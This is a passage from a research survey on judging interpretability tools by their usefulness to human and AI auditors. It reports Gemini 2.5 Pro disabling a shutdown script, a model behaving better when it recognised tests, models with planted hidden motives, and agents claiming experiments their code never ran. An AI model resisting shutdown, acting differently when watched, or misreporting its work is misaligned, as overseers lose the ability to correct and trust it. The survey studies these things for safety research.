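This may explain why the same kinds of tools do better on planted behaviours. A planted behaviour can show up in the activations as a concept that doesn't fit the context, so an auditor can look for such concepts. This strategy doesn't help when the cause is an ordinary phrase in the prompt, because the concepts related to it seem to belong there.

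The test excluded steering and activation patching, because an agent that could intervene on the model would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The test is also artificial, since anyone with access to the model could edit the prompt and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues reply that auditors most need these tools when they can't check the answer, so it is a bad sign if a tool fails in cases where they can.

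### Natural language autoencoders in a planted audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested agents on the model from Marks and colleagues' exercise, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits and a single hidden motive behind them. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the tool identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

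The tool did improve the agents' results, although agents with it still failed at least 85% of the time. The improvement also depended on training the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had found a feature related to the hidden motive, a choice that would be harder to make in a real audit. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's habits but not the motive.

The tool's value also depended on which training data the agents could search. It helped agents that could search all of it. But agents that could search only the early training data, which included documents about the motive, did well by searching alone, and the tool was "almost a distraction".

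The researchers also changed the grading rules from an earlier study because they thought the old rules gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new grader against 22 reports they had marked themselves. The change may well have been fair, but it could favour agents with the tool, so results under both sets of rules would be useful.

### From agents to people

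No published study seems to have given people and agents the same audits, with and without the same tool for examining the model's internals. The closest comparison comes from separate experiments in which people and agents audited the model with the hidden motive, using different tools.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain what the parts of six known circuits do and compared its answers with explanations that human researchers had published. The agent did fairly well, but it had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others without running experiments. The human explanations were also imperfect. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word or word piece, but this received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new examples. Even a perfect match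 would show only that agents can reach the same answers as experts, not that a tool helps agents and experts equally.

More evidence comes from studies of explanations in general. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study of two kinds of explanation with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some models matched the human participants better than others did.

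Other attempts to simulate participants have had mixed results. In an experiment on political headlines, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone measuring uplift, because they need to know how large the effect is. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found that it did not simulate them accurately. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) sensibly argues that researchers must show that agents and people behave alike before using one to draw conclusions about the other.

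These studies asked models to imitate people, but the agents in the audits were only trying to succeed at the task. Those agents differ from human auditors in several ways that could make a tool look better or worse than it would with people.

An agent can read far more than a person can. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the agent could request up to 160 natural language autoencoder descriptions for a single prediction. If each was 200 words long, a person would need about two hours to read them. A tool that helps an agent search through a lot of noisy text could be useless to someone with an hour for the whole audit. But a person who has only skimmed a long conversation might benefit from a summary that gives an agent no new information.

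The *AuditBench* software kept the agent working until it had used its allowance, while a person may stop sooner because they get tired or find a plausible answer. On the other hand, a laboratory can train its staff to use a tool, so they might ignore it less often than Haiku 4.5 did.

Agents also bring extensive prior knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped researchers explain, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. The first three guesses included the researchers' explanation in at least six of ten attempts at each behaviour. A tool that only suggests hypotheses may add little for such an agent but could still help a person with fewer ideas. Agents may even know the answer to a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an auditor model unaware of the earlier exercise.

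Persuasive explanations can mislead agents as well as people. In *Pando*, agents given false explanations named the irrelevant facts in them 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones. If the same explanation can help one language model and harm another, a test with a single agent gives little reason to assume it will affect people the same way. Nobody has measured whether people or agents are more easily misled by the output of an internals-based tool.

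The experiments provide almost no evidence about visual displays. The agents received text, such as lists of SAE features, but human users often work with graphs, coloured grids or sliders. Depending on how well it is designed, a display might help a person see a pattern that would be hard to find in a list, or it might hide the pattern.

Positive results with agents probably transfer to people better than negative ones. If an agent finds a flaw more often with a tool, the tool's output must contain something useful, and a person with enough time might be able to use it too. If the tool doesn't help the agent, the output could be useless, or the agent could have already known the information or used it badly. Neither result shows how much the tool would help people.

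Agents are still useful for preparing human studies. *UXAgent* (2025) describes a system in which agents try out websites, and presents agents as a way to pilot a study before testing real people. Five professional researchers found its results "very helpful" for improving a study's design, although the agents' behaviour was too detailed to seem human. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations at scale, but likewise does not treat them as a replacement for human participants. A laboratory could use agents to find audits that are neither trivial nor impossible, then spend its experts' time on those.

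### If agents become the main users

The scarcity of controlled user studies matters less if AI agents will be using the tools. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers have spent decades designing for human readers, and argues that they should now build tools for agents. Barez and colleagues describe agents that already choose and run interpretability tools on their own. Agents can check more models and conversations than people have time for, and they will probably keep improving.

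If agents are the intended users of interpretability tools, *AuditBench* tests real users on something close to their real task, and an experiment with people would be less realistic. This is a strong argument against requiring a human study of every tool. For example, a company that will give SAE features only to agents has little reason to test whether its staff can understand them.

Someone still has to decide whether to believe an agent and what to do about its findings. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan says that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting agents' experiments, not running them. Tan gives examples of agents that claimed to have tested a network by removing parts of it when their code had not done so. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model audited medical prediction networks. It described accidental quirks of the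 networks' training as accurately as the patterns researchers had planted, so someone still had to work out which findings mattered.

People may not review AI agents' work very critically. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 71 auditors worked both with and without AI agents. They often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Some of those drafts may have been good enough to accept, so this doesn't prove that the auditors were careless. Still, a person's approval of a report doesn't guarantee that they checked it.

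Some researchers also want people to understand the models themselves. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models should teach users how the models work. Because the user's responses are part of the method, it can't be fully tested without people. The paper concedes that this approach is less suitable when a model may be deceptive and the stakes are high.

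If agents take over the investigation, human studies would need a different task. Participants could read a mixture of sound and faulty audit reports, some with evidence from the internals-based tool and some without. Researchers would measure how many faulty reports participants reject without rejecting the sound ones.

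## The case for judging interpretability by its usefulness

Experiments with people and AI agents measure what someone can do with a tool. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have argued that the whole field should judge its work in roughly this way. They all argue that because interpretability tools are meant to help with tasks such as finding a model's flaws, researchers should test them on those tasks. A convincing example or a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a tool helps.

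That argument calls for a controlled user study only if people will perform the task and rely on the tool's output. The main calls for usefulness differ on this point, and a researcher could satisfy some of them without recruiting anyone.

### An engineer's standard

Stephen Casper made an early version of the argument in a series of posts, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He takes the position of an engineer who has to fix a model and doesn't care which technique does it.

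Casper's main illustration, in *EIS II* (2023), starts from a real failure in 2015, when a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. He imagines two researchers working on the problem. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and she supports her explanation with five types of evidence. When someone edits the model accordingly, it starts to classify many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

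Casper made up the outcome, so the story is no evidence that better data usually beats editing a model. According to a reader's comment, Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. But the story still illustrates how a researcher could collect five types of evidence for an explanation and skip the test that matters to an engineer. Casper concludes that interpretability tools compete with every other way of doing the same job and should be judged by the same standard.

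Casper also criticizes researchers who rely on intuition. If a picture that strongly activates a neuron looks like a dog, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the neuron detects dogs. Finding that the neuron is active on some photographs of dogs adds a little support, but the neuron may do other things too. Casper wants the researcher to use the interpretation, for instance by removing the neuron and checking what the model can no longer do.

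Casper would accept a tool that helps either people or automated processes, so his standard does not require human participants. Some of his work has used them, though. Orgad and colleagues describe a competition he helped organise, which tested whether people could use synthetic pictures to identify hidden triggers in image models. The detection rate reached 49%, significantly better than with methods that work from existing data.

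### Proxy tasks

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar position after years of trying to reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers start with a "North Star", the safety problem they ultimately want to solve, and then choose a "proxy task", an objective task on current models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is good enough if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress on the safety problem.

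The team's best evidence is its own experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving their reconstruction scores, but couldn't say what a lower error meant for anyone using an SAE. It learned more from proxy tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, although they were good at revealing things that researchers had not thought to look for. The team made SAEs a lower priority, and doubts that it could have made this decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

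This is one team's account of its own past, and nobody knows how a similar team using different methods would have done. But the account is more credible because the researchers are criticising work they had invested in heavily.

Nanda and colleagues' favourite success comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests. When researchers steered the model's activations away from evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than simple steering. Nanda and colleagues say the steering direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case steering could have caused some of the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They doubt that this happened.

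The proxy tasks that Nanda and colleagues accept may or may not involve people. They praise the exercise in which teams audited a model without knowing its hidden objective, because the task was to understand the model. They would also accept a prediction about the effect of changing a particular activation, which a computer can check.

Judging interpretability by its usefulness leaves open whether the most useful method involves examining the model's internals at all. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was about to shut it down, researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied, so they had their answer and stopped investigating.

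The main danger is that researchers optimise for the proxy instead of the goal. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss every model that lies without saying so. Involving people does not remove this danger. In the hidden-objective exercise, the auditors could search a dataset containing a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents. Some successful audits therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, which Nanda and colleagues doubt would work on a real case.

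### Decisions that people would not otherwise have made

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research "actionable" if its insights guide actions that serve some purpose outside interpretability. They define actions as decisions that people would not have made without the insight. This definition is close to requiring uplift. The audit of Claude's Russian replies may not meet it.

They rate actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions for carrying it out. Validation is how well the evidence supports the action's value, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation. Some important work scores low on both. One early paper described a transformer's MLP layers as a memory that stores keys and values, but it didn't recommend any action. Other researchers later used the idea to develop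 methods for editing facts in a model.

The validation scale is fairly lenient. Orgad and colleagues put the study of grandmasters and AlphaZero in the highest category on both scales, even though it had no human control group. They also accept qualitative evidence. A paper could therefore score highly for validation without showing that its tool caused the result.

Their detailed criteria are stricter and depend on the kind of action. If researchers use a tool to change a model, they should compare it with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. For example, they could test whether steering with SAE features makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably than a well-written prompt does. Such comparisons need no human participants. Interpretability methods often do worse in them, and on the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning frequently steered models better.

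If an explanation is supposed to improve people's decisions, Orgad and colleagues want researchers to measure those decisions, including how fast people make them and how much they rely on the model. They say this usually requires experiments with human subjects, since earlier studies found that explanations do not reliably help. They also want researchers to check whether users can understand the explanation and whether it stays the same when the input changes slightly.

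### Four tasks for human evaluators

Barez and colleagues make the strictest proposal, which is to test every method on five dimensions. Automated tests can cover four of them: whether the method credits the right components, how much of a behaviour those components account for, how stable the findings are, and whether the components cause the behaviour. The fifth is whether people can understand and use the explanations. They say a strong method should do well on all five, so automated tests alone are not enough.

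They propose four tasks for the human part. The prediction task tests whether people can predict a model's behaviour (explanation utility), and the intervention task tests whether they can fix its errors (debugging utility). In the identification task, people see faulty outputs and try to name the cause, and researchers record their accuracy and time. In the agreement task, several people explain the same thing, such as what an SAE feature represents, and researchers measure how closely their answers match.

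The first three tasks can measure uplift, whereas the agreement task measures only consistency. Barez and colleagues suggest a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two auditors label the same 100 features as related to deception or not. Each labels ten as related, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.44. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the auditors were right, because the same examples could mislead both of them. Their shared interpretation also may not help either of them find a flaw.

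This matters because none of the priorities that Barez and colleagues recommend for individual methods is a comparison of people with and without the tool. For SAEs, their priority on the human dimension is consistency between descriptions of a feature, including descriptions written by AI models. For circuits, it is the quality of the description and the balance between its simplicity and how much it explains. These suggestions do not exclude other measures, but a researcher could follow them closely and never learn whether the method helps anyone.

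The calls also have different consequences for the laboratory that wants to know whether its SAE browser helps human auditors:

| Call | A result that would count in the browser's favour | Are people required? |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | People or AI agents find more flaws with the browser than with the best alternative | No |
| Nanda and colleagues | SAE features expose a planted flaw that simpler methods miss | No |
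| Orgad and colleagues | Auditors make better decisions with the browser | Yes, because it is meant to help people decide |
| Barez and colleagues | The features pass the automated tests, and people predict or fix models better with the browser | Yes, for one dimension of five |

### A useful tool that nobody has to understand

The calls can differ so much because a tool can be useful without helping anyone understand the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), for example, describes probes that Google DeepMind researchers trained to recognise prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Gemini already computes its activations when it processes a prompt, so the only extra computation is running the small probe, which takes far less than having another language model read every prompt.

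A high score from the probe can trigger an alarm without anyone needing to know which features of the prompt raised it. The researchers do need to know how often the probe is wrong, and this is a difficult problem because harmful requests closely resemble requests from people defending their own systems. They didn't need a user study to find that probes trained on short texts did not work well on long ones, because they could run the probes on labelled prompts.

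People become relevant again if they have to act on the alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a probe flags nine of them along with 1% of the others. It raises about 109 alarms, nine of them justified. If each alarm sends the prompt to a slower and more accurate AI monitor, the company can evaluate the whole system automatically. But if an employee has to decide which of the 109 users to suspend, her judgement affects the outcome too. She can't use the score alone to distinguish between cases with the same score. An explanation might help or mislead her, and the company would have to test this with reviewers.

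Nanda and colleagues openly include tools like this. They describe steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a use of the model's internals that is not interpretability, because the researchers used it to control the model rather than to understand it. For oversight, a probe can help people notice a problem, and steering can help them correct one. A laboratory might reasonably be satisfied with that, but it should not cite either as evidence that its staff understand the model.

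### How much a tool could help

Even when people are the intended users, a small effect in an experiment is hard to interpret, because the tool may be poor or the task may have left little room for improvement. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman describes a way to tell these apart that she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun.

They treat the task as a decision under uncertainty. Someone chooses an action $a$, the true state of affairs is $\theta$, and a rule $S(a,\theta)$ scores the choice. Information $x$ can raise the expected score of an ideal decision-maker by

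$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[S(a,\theta)\mid x]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[S(a,\theta)]$$

The first term is the best expected score with the information, and the second is the best without it. For example, a laboratory that has to release or hold back each of its models might score one point for a correct decision and none for a wrong one. If 95% of the models are safe, releasing all of them scores 0.95 on average, so perfect information could add only 0.05, and a tool that adds 0.03 provides most of the possible benefit. If half the models are unsafe, perfect information could add 0.50, so the same gain is a small share of the possible benefit.

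Hullman recommends calculating this limit before recruiting anyone, then running a randomised experiment to measure how much people actually gain. The calculation cannot replace the experiment, because an explanation can help real people even if it gives an ideal decision-maker no new information. Many explanations draw only on an input and the model's prediction, so they add no information for an ideal decision-maker who has both. Explanations of a model's internals may give an auditor new information, because she cannot work out the model's activations from a conversation with it.

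The scoring rule can also leave out something that matters. In a comment on Hullman's post, a reader imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol anyway out of principle, and they would score worse if the only measure is regret. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when the researchers have specified the problem wrongly. Likewise, in an auditing experiment that scores only the planted flaw, an auditor who discovers a different, more serious flaw would get no credit for it.

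### The defence of curiosity

All these standards assume that researchers know what they want a tool for. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), a talk responding to the Google DeepMind team, argues that some of the most important discoveries come from people who don't. Bau's example is Venetian glass. By 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, which were enormously useful. In 1609, Galileo ground Murano glass into a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships that nobody could see with the naked eye until hours later. The senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

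A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story also supports testing, because the senators could wait for the ships to arrive and confirm what the telescope had shown. That gave people some reason to trust it when Galileo looked at things they could not check. Testing an interpretability tool on planted flaws could likewise give researchers some reason to trust it before they use it to study something unknown.

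Richard Ngo objects more generally in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thinks that asking researchers to plan for impact steers them away from such breakthroughs. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and information theory until digital communication.

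These examples show that research that looks useless can turn out to be useful, but they give little evidence of how often this happens. People remember number theory because it became useful and forget the obscure theories that never did. Potts expects interpretability to make AI safer eventually but says he has no success story to point to yet. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without analysing its internals.

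In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI gives an AI-specific reason to value understanding. He compares behavioural tests to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Switching to a proper debugger may reveal several false assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning, whereas researchers who understand why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

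Gao does want researchers to test their explanations. He wants them to replace a model's activations with ones simulated from the explanations and check that the model still performs well, and to remove everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for progress. His team has found circuits with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons for behaviours that once seemed to need more than two dozen whole attention heads, although it trained new, simpler models to do this.

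These automated tests measure whether an explanation is accurate and complete, but not whether a person can use it. One critic replied to Gao that no human could hold a full explanation of a large model in their head, because the model has absorbed too much detail about the world. If that is right, an explanation could get a perfect score and still not help an auditor answer her particular question.

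Another worry is that usefulness tests will gradually crowd out understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers have to put extra effort into working with internals, yet must beat black-box methods that don't require it. Only projects that beat the baseline will then survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. A single standard for the whole field could plausibly have this effect, but none of the main proposals recommends one. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is essential and need not be immediately actionable. Nanda and colleagues want some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but think that too many already do so because they enjoy it.

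Nanda and colleagues set a time limit for their own exploratory projects, often about two weeks, and then look for a proxy task on which their discovery makes a difference. They may choose the task after making the discovery, which is a sensible way to decide whether a project deserves more time. It is weaker evidence that the discovery is useful, because someone who tries enough tasks will probably find one where it seems to help. A new test on a task chosen in advance would address this. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is guided more by curiosity and mainly uses objective tasks as a final check.

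Bau considers expanding what people understand a more important reason to study AI than scientific curiosity. He wants people to still be able to make sense of a world full of intelligent machines, and he recommends the work with chess grandmasters as an example. Research with that aim succeeds only if people learn something, so researchers need to test whether they have, preferably with a control group.

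## The objection that the tools are too immature to test

Someone can agree that interpretability tools should eventually prove useful to people and still think it is too early to check. The full case for waiting has four parts:

- If a study finds no benefit, the cause may be a clumsy interface or too little training, while the method behind the tool is sound.
- Researchers replace their tools faster than anyone can finish a study.
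- Early tests favour whatever is easy to measure, and a bad result could end a promising line of work.
- The tools' explanations are not yet accurate enough to be worth a user's time.

These claims can be true or false independently and call for different remedies. For example, a better interface does not correct an inaccurate explanation.

### A warning from human-computer interaction

The best general argument for waiting comes from human-computer interaction. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) argue that testing a design on users too early can do more harm than good. Their term "usability evaluation" covers controlled user studies as well as simpler methods, such as watching people use a system in a laboratory.

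They compare an early design to a sketch, which has gaps because its purpose is to convey an idea. If researchers test the sketch as though it were nearly finished, users will run into the gaps and the idea may be abandoned. A comparison with an established rival is especially risky because the rival has had years of refinement. Developers who do keep the idea may spend their time fixing the faults users found instead of considering quite different designs. Tests also reveal problems more easily than benefits, so a flawed design with great potential can look worse than a polished one with little.

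Greenberg and Buxton also distinguish between being usable and being useful. Early airline reservation websites were terrible to use, but people used them because they were worth the trouble.

One of their historical examples is Guglielmo Marconi, who in 1901 sent the letter S across the Atlantic as three clicks of Morse code. He needed balloons to lift the antenna, and the clicks were so faint that many scientists thought he had mistaken atmospheric noise for a signal. A usability test would have gone badly. It would also have overlooked broadcast radio, which Marconi did not foresee, as he was thinking of ships.

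But a different early test would have helped a lot. Marconi was listening for a letter he expected to hear. If a colleague in Britain had picked letters at random and Marconi had written down what he heard, getting five in a row right by luck would have been almost impossible. This test would not have required comfortable equipment or any idea of what radio would become.

The examples are also all successes. Ivan Sutherland's drawing program Sketchpad, for instance, had no user evaluation in 1963 and went on to shape computer graphics. Nobody has a list of the systems from that time that an early test would have rightly rejected.

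Greenberg and Buxton were writing about human-computer interaction, which had the opposite problem from interpretability. Almost all papers accepted at CHI, the field's main conference, included some evaluation, and researchers told Greenberg and Buxton that a paper without a quantitative study had little chance of acceptance. They wanted reviewers to accept other evidence, such as case studies and design critiques by experienced colleagues. They also wrote that it would be "just as inappropriate to drop usability testing altogether", and mechanistic interpretability is closer to that situation.

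### Who makes the objection in interpretability

Nobody in mechanistic interpretability appears to have published the four claims together as an argument against user studies. The full objection is a reconstruction, and some of the claims have more published support than others.

The worry about measurement has the clearest support. Olah and Jermyn argue that the field is too young to know which numbers matter, but they are defending qualitative research, not arguing against experiments with users. On accuracy, Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluations without people when a method is not yet mature. The claim that tools change too fast is an inference from how researchers in the field behave.

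*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026) comes closest to making the whole objection. It reports a project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that tested activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. The team found the oracles of little use for safety tasks, but added that it was "plausible we were evaluating them wrong" and that the problems probably came from how the oracles were trained, not from a fundamental limit.

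### What went wrong with activation oracles

The MATS researchers used oracles that the method's inventors had released for the model Qwen 3. They asked an oracle what the model was uncertain about as it worked through problems in subjects such as geometry and physics. About half of the 77 answers, such as "uncertain about its calculations", were too vague to be useful. Others were oddly wrong. For example, the oracle described the model as unsure how many fish were in a pond when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

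It was harder to tell whether correct answers came from the activations. The inventors trained oracles partly to identify words near a given position in a text. If the model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle's answer mentions uncertainty about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the words.

One experiment controlled for this. The researchers gave the model either a complete problem, such as one stating that a pool was 25 metres long and 10 metres wide, or a version without the dimensions. They inserted the same neutral words into the model's reasoning for both versions and queried the oracle about the activations for those words. An oracle that could detect whether information was missing should have given different answers for the two versions. The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. Even when the problem was complete, it reported missing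 information 59% of the time.

The oracles did detect some things that were not apparent from the text. When the researchers steered the model very slightly towards the concept of a pirate, its replies still looked ordinary to another language model, but the oracle's output mentioned "the mysteries of the sea". The researchers suspect that the activations of model organisms are constantly shifted in a similar way, which would explain why oracles had looked better in earlier tests on planted behaviours.

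These tests were small, covered one family of models, and involved no outside users. They are still good evidence that this version was not ready for a controlled study of how well people can find out what a model is uncertain about.

### A more hopeful view of neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gave the field a much more optimistic assessment. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped persuade other researchers that individual neurons were too tangled to interpret. For example, a famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Researchers built SAEs largely to separate those concepts.

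Cammarata now thinks the early evidence was misread. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he argues that the famous neuron was detecting a V shape common to cats and cars. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. His 2023 project at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in another model interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

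He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the figure depends on choices such as how many weak activations to count. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers so far understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside a leading model.

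Better evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

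Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, partly agree. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. But one of their examples shows that a readable neuron can still have an unhelpful label. A neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the model recalls either the password cracker John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

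Even if the neurons are legible, people may not be able to read enough of them. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest neurons per layer for each token, about 8% of the total, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. For a reply of 100 tokens, that still leaves 32,000 activations in a single layer. The problem seems to grow with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

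If the optimistic evidence holds up, the parts of a model may already have accurate descriptions, which removes one reason to delay user studies. The studies also become more relevant, because someone has to test whether an auditor can pick the important descriptions out of thousands.

### A null result may reflect the interface

If auditors with an SAE browser find no more flaws than auditors without it, the features may contain nothing useful, or the browser may be too hard to navigate. One experiment with one browser can't distinguish between these explanations.

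Small formative studies, which aim to improve a tool rather than measure uplift, can fix much of this in advance. The builders watch a few people use the tool and correct what goes wrong, as the PatchLens team did before its main experiment. Greenberg and Buxton's expert critiques serve a similar purpose with even less effort.

The experiment can also test a kind of information, such as SAE features, in several formats. Some auditors could use the browser, others could read a written summary, and others could put questions to a trained operator. In each format, some audits would use real features and others decoy features from an unrelated model. If $\bar{Y}_j$ is the success rate with format $j$, the average benefit of real information over $J$ formats is

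$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\,\bar{Y}_j(\text{real}) - \bar{Y}_j(\text{decoy})\,\right]$$

If real features do not help auditors in any format, a poor interface is much less likely to be the reason. Decoys could mislead auditors and make the real features look good by comparison, so the study would also need a group that receives neither.

A null result could reflect a poor interface, so it should be interpreted carefully, but this does not justify avoiding the experiment. A bad interface can hide a benefit but is unlikely to create one, so a positive result with a rough tool would still be impressive. A laboratory whose auditors already use the browser also needs to know whether the current version helps them.

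### Tools change quickly

The field does move fast. In July 2024, Chris Olah wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, but that researchers had since made great progress on it. In 2025, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made SAEs a lower priority. In 2026, Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation for the early evidence. A user study of a particular SAE browser, begun in 2024, might have interested few people by the time it was published.

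However, the experiment itself need not take long. In the audit study, 20 auditors would each do ten one-hour audits, which would take two working weeks at one a day. Building the flawed models, recruiting auditors and preparing the tool would take most of the time. The models can be reused to test the next tool, as long as the new auditors don't know what the flaws are. *AuditBench* already includes 56 such models.

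Some kinds of tool also last much longer than their individual versions. Researchers have been training SAEs on language models since 2023, long enough to have run several user studies. A result about showing features with example texts would still have applied after any one feature browser was replaced.

Rapid change is therefore a good reason to avoid long studies of minor versions, but only a weak reason to avoid user studies altogether. Researchers need to repeat the comparison between a tool and its alternatives from time to time, partly because the alternatives improve too. If a new chat model can find a flaw just by asking the right questions, an internals-based tool that once helped may no longer add anything.

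### Early tests can end good research

Cammarata's essay provides the best example of this danger, if he is right. In 2023, researchers scored the neurons of language models and found hardly any that they could interpret. In a small model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Many researchers turned to SAEs. Cammarata thinks neurons looked so hopeless partly because the tools were weak. If so, premature measurements led much of the field away from a good approach for about three years.

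Those measurements were not user studies, and other observations also pointed to superposition. But the example shows that a precise score from an immature method can have a lasting effect. A score from a controlled user study could have a similar effect, particularly if the study scores only whether participants find one planted flaw and the tool is most useful for unexpected discoveries.

This concern is strongest when a study would decide whether research may continue. A conference that rejected every new method without proven uplift would probably lose some valuable ideas, and Greenberg and Buxton's criticism would apply to it. Interpretability is far from that point, since user studies are still rare. Researchers can also limit the harm by saying in advance which decision a study will inform. A poor result could be a reason not to use the browser in next month's audits without being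 a reason to stop work on SAEs.

Greenberg and Buxton also complain that researchers often look for one situation in which their new technique wins. They think such a test shows little, because almost anyone could find such a situation. Once a tool is past the sketch stage, they want experiments that try to prove its makers wrong. Few interpretability tools have been tested this way with human users.

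### Explanations may not be accurate enough

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that SAEs could still be useful, and that researchers did not know how to evaluate their quality.

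Both could be right, because the accuracy that users need depends on what they do with the output. Consider an auditor who treats each explanation as a lead and checks it by other means. If a fraction $p$ of the leads are true and unrelated to one another, and each takes $t$ minutes to check, the probability of finding at least one true lead in $T$ minutes is

$$1 - (1-p)^{T/t}$$

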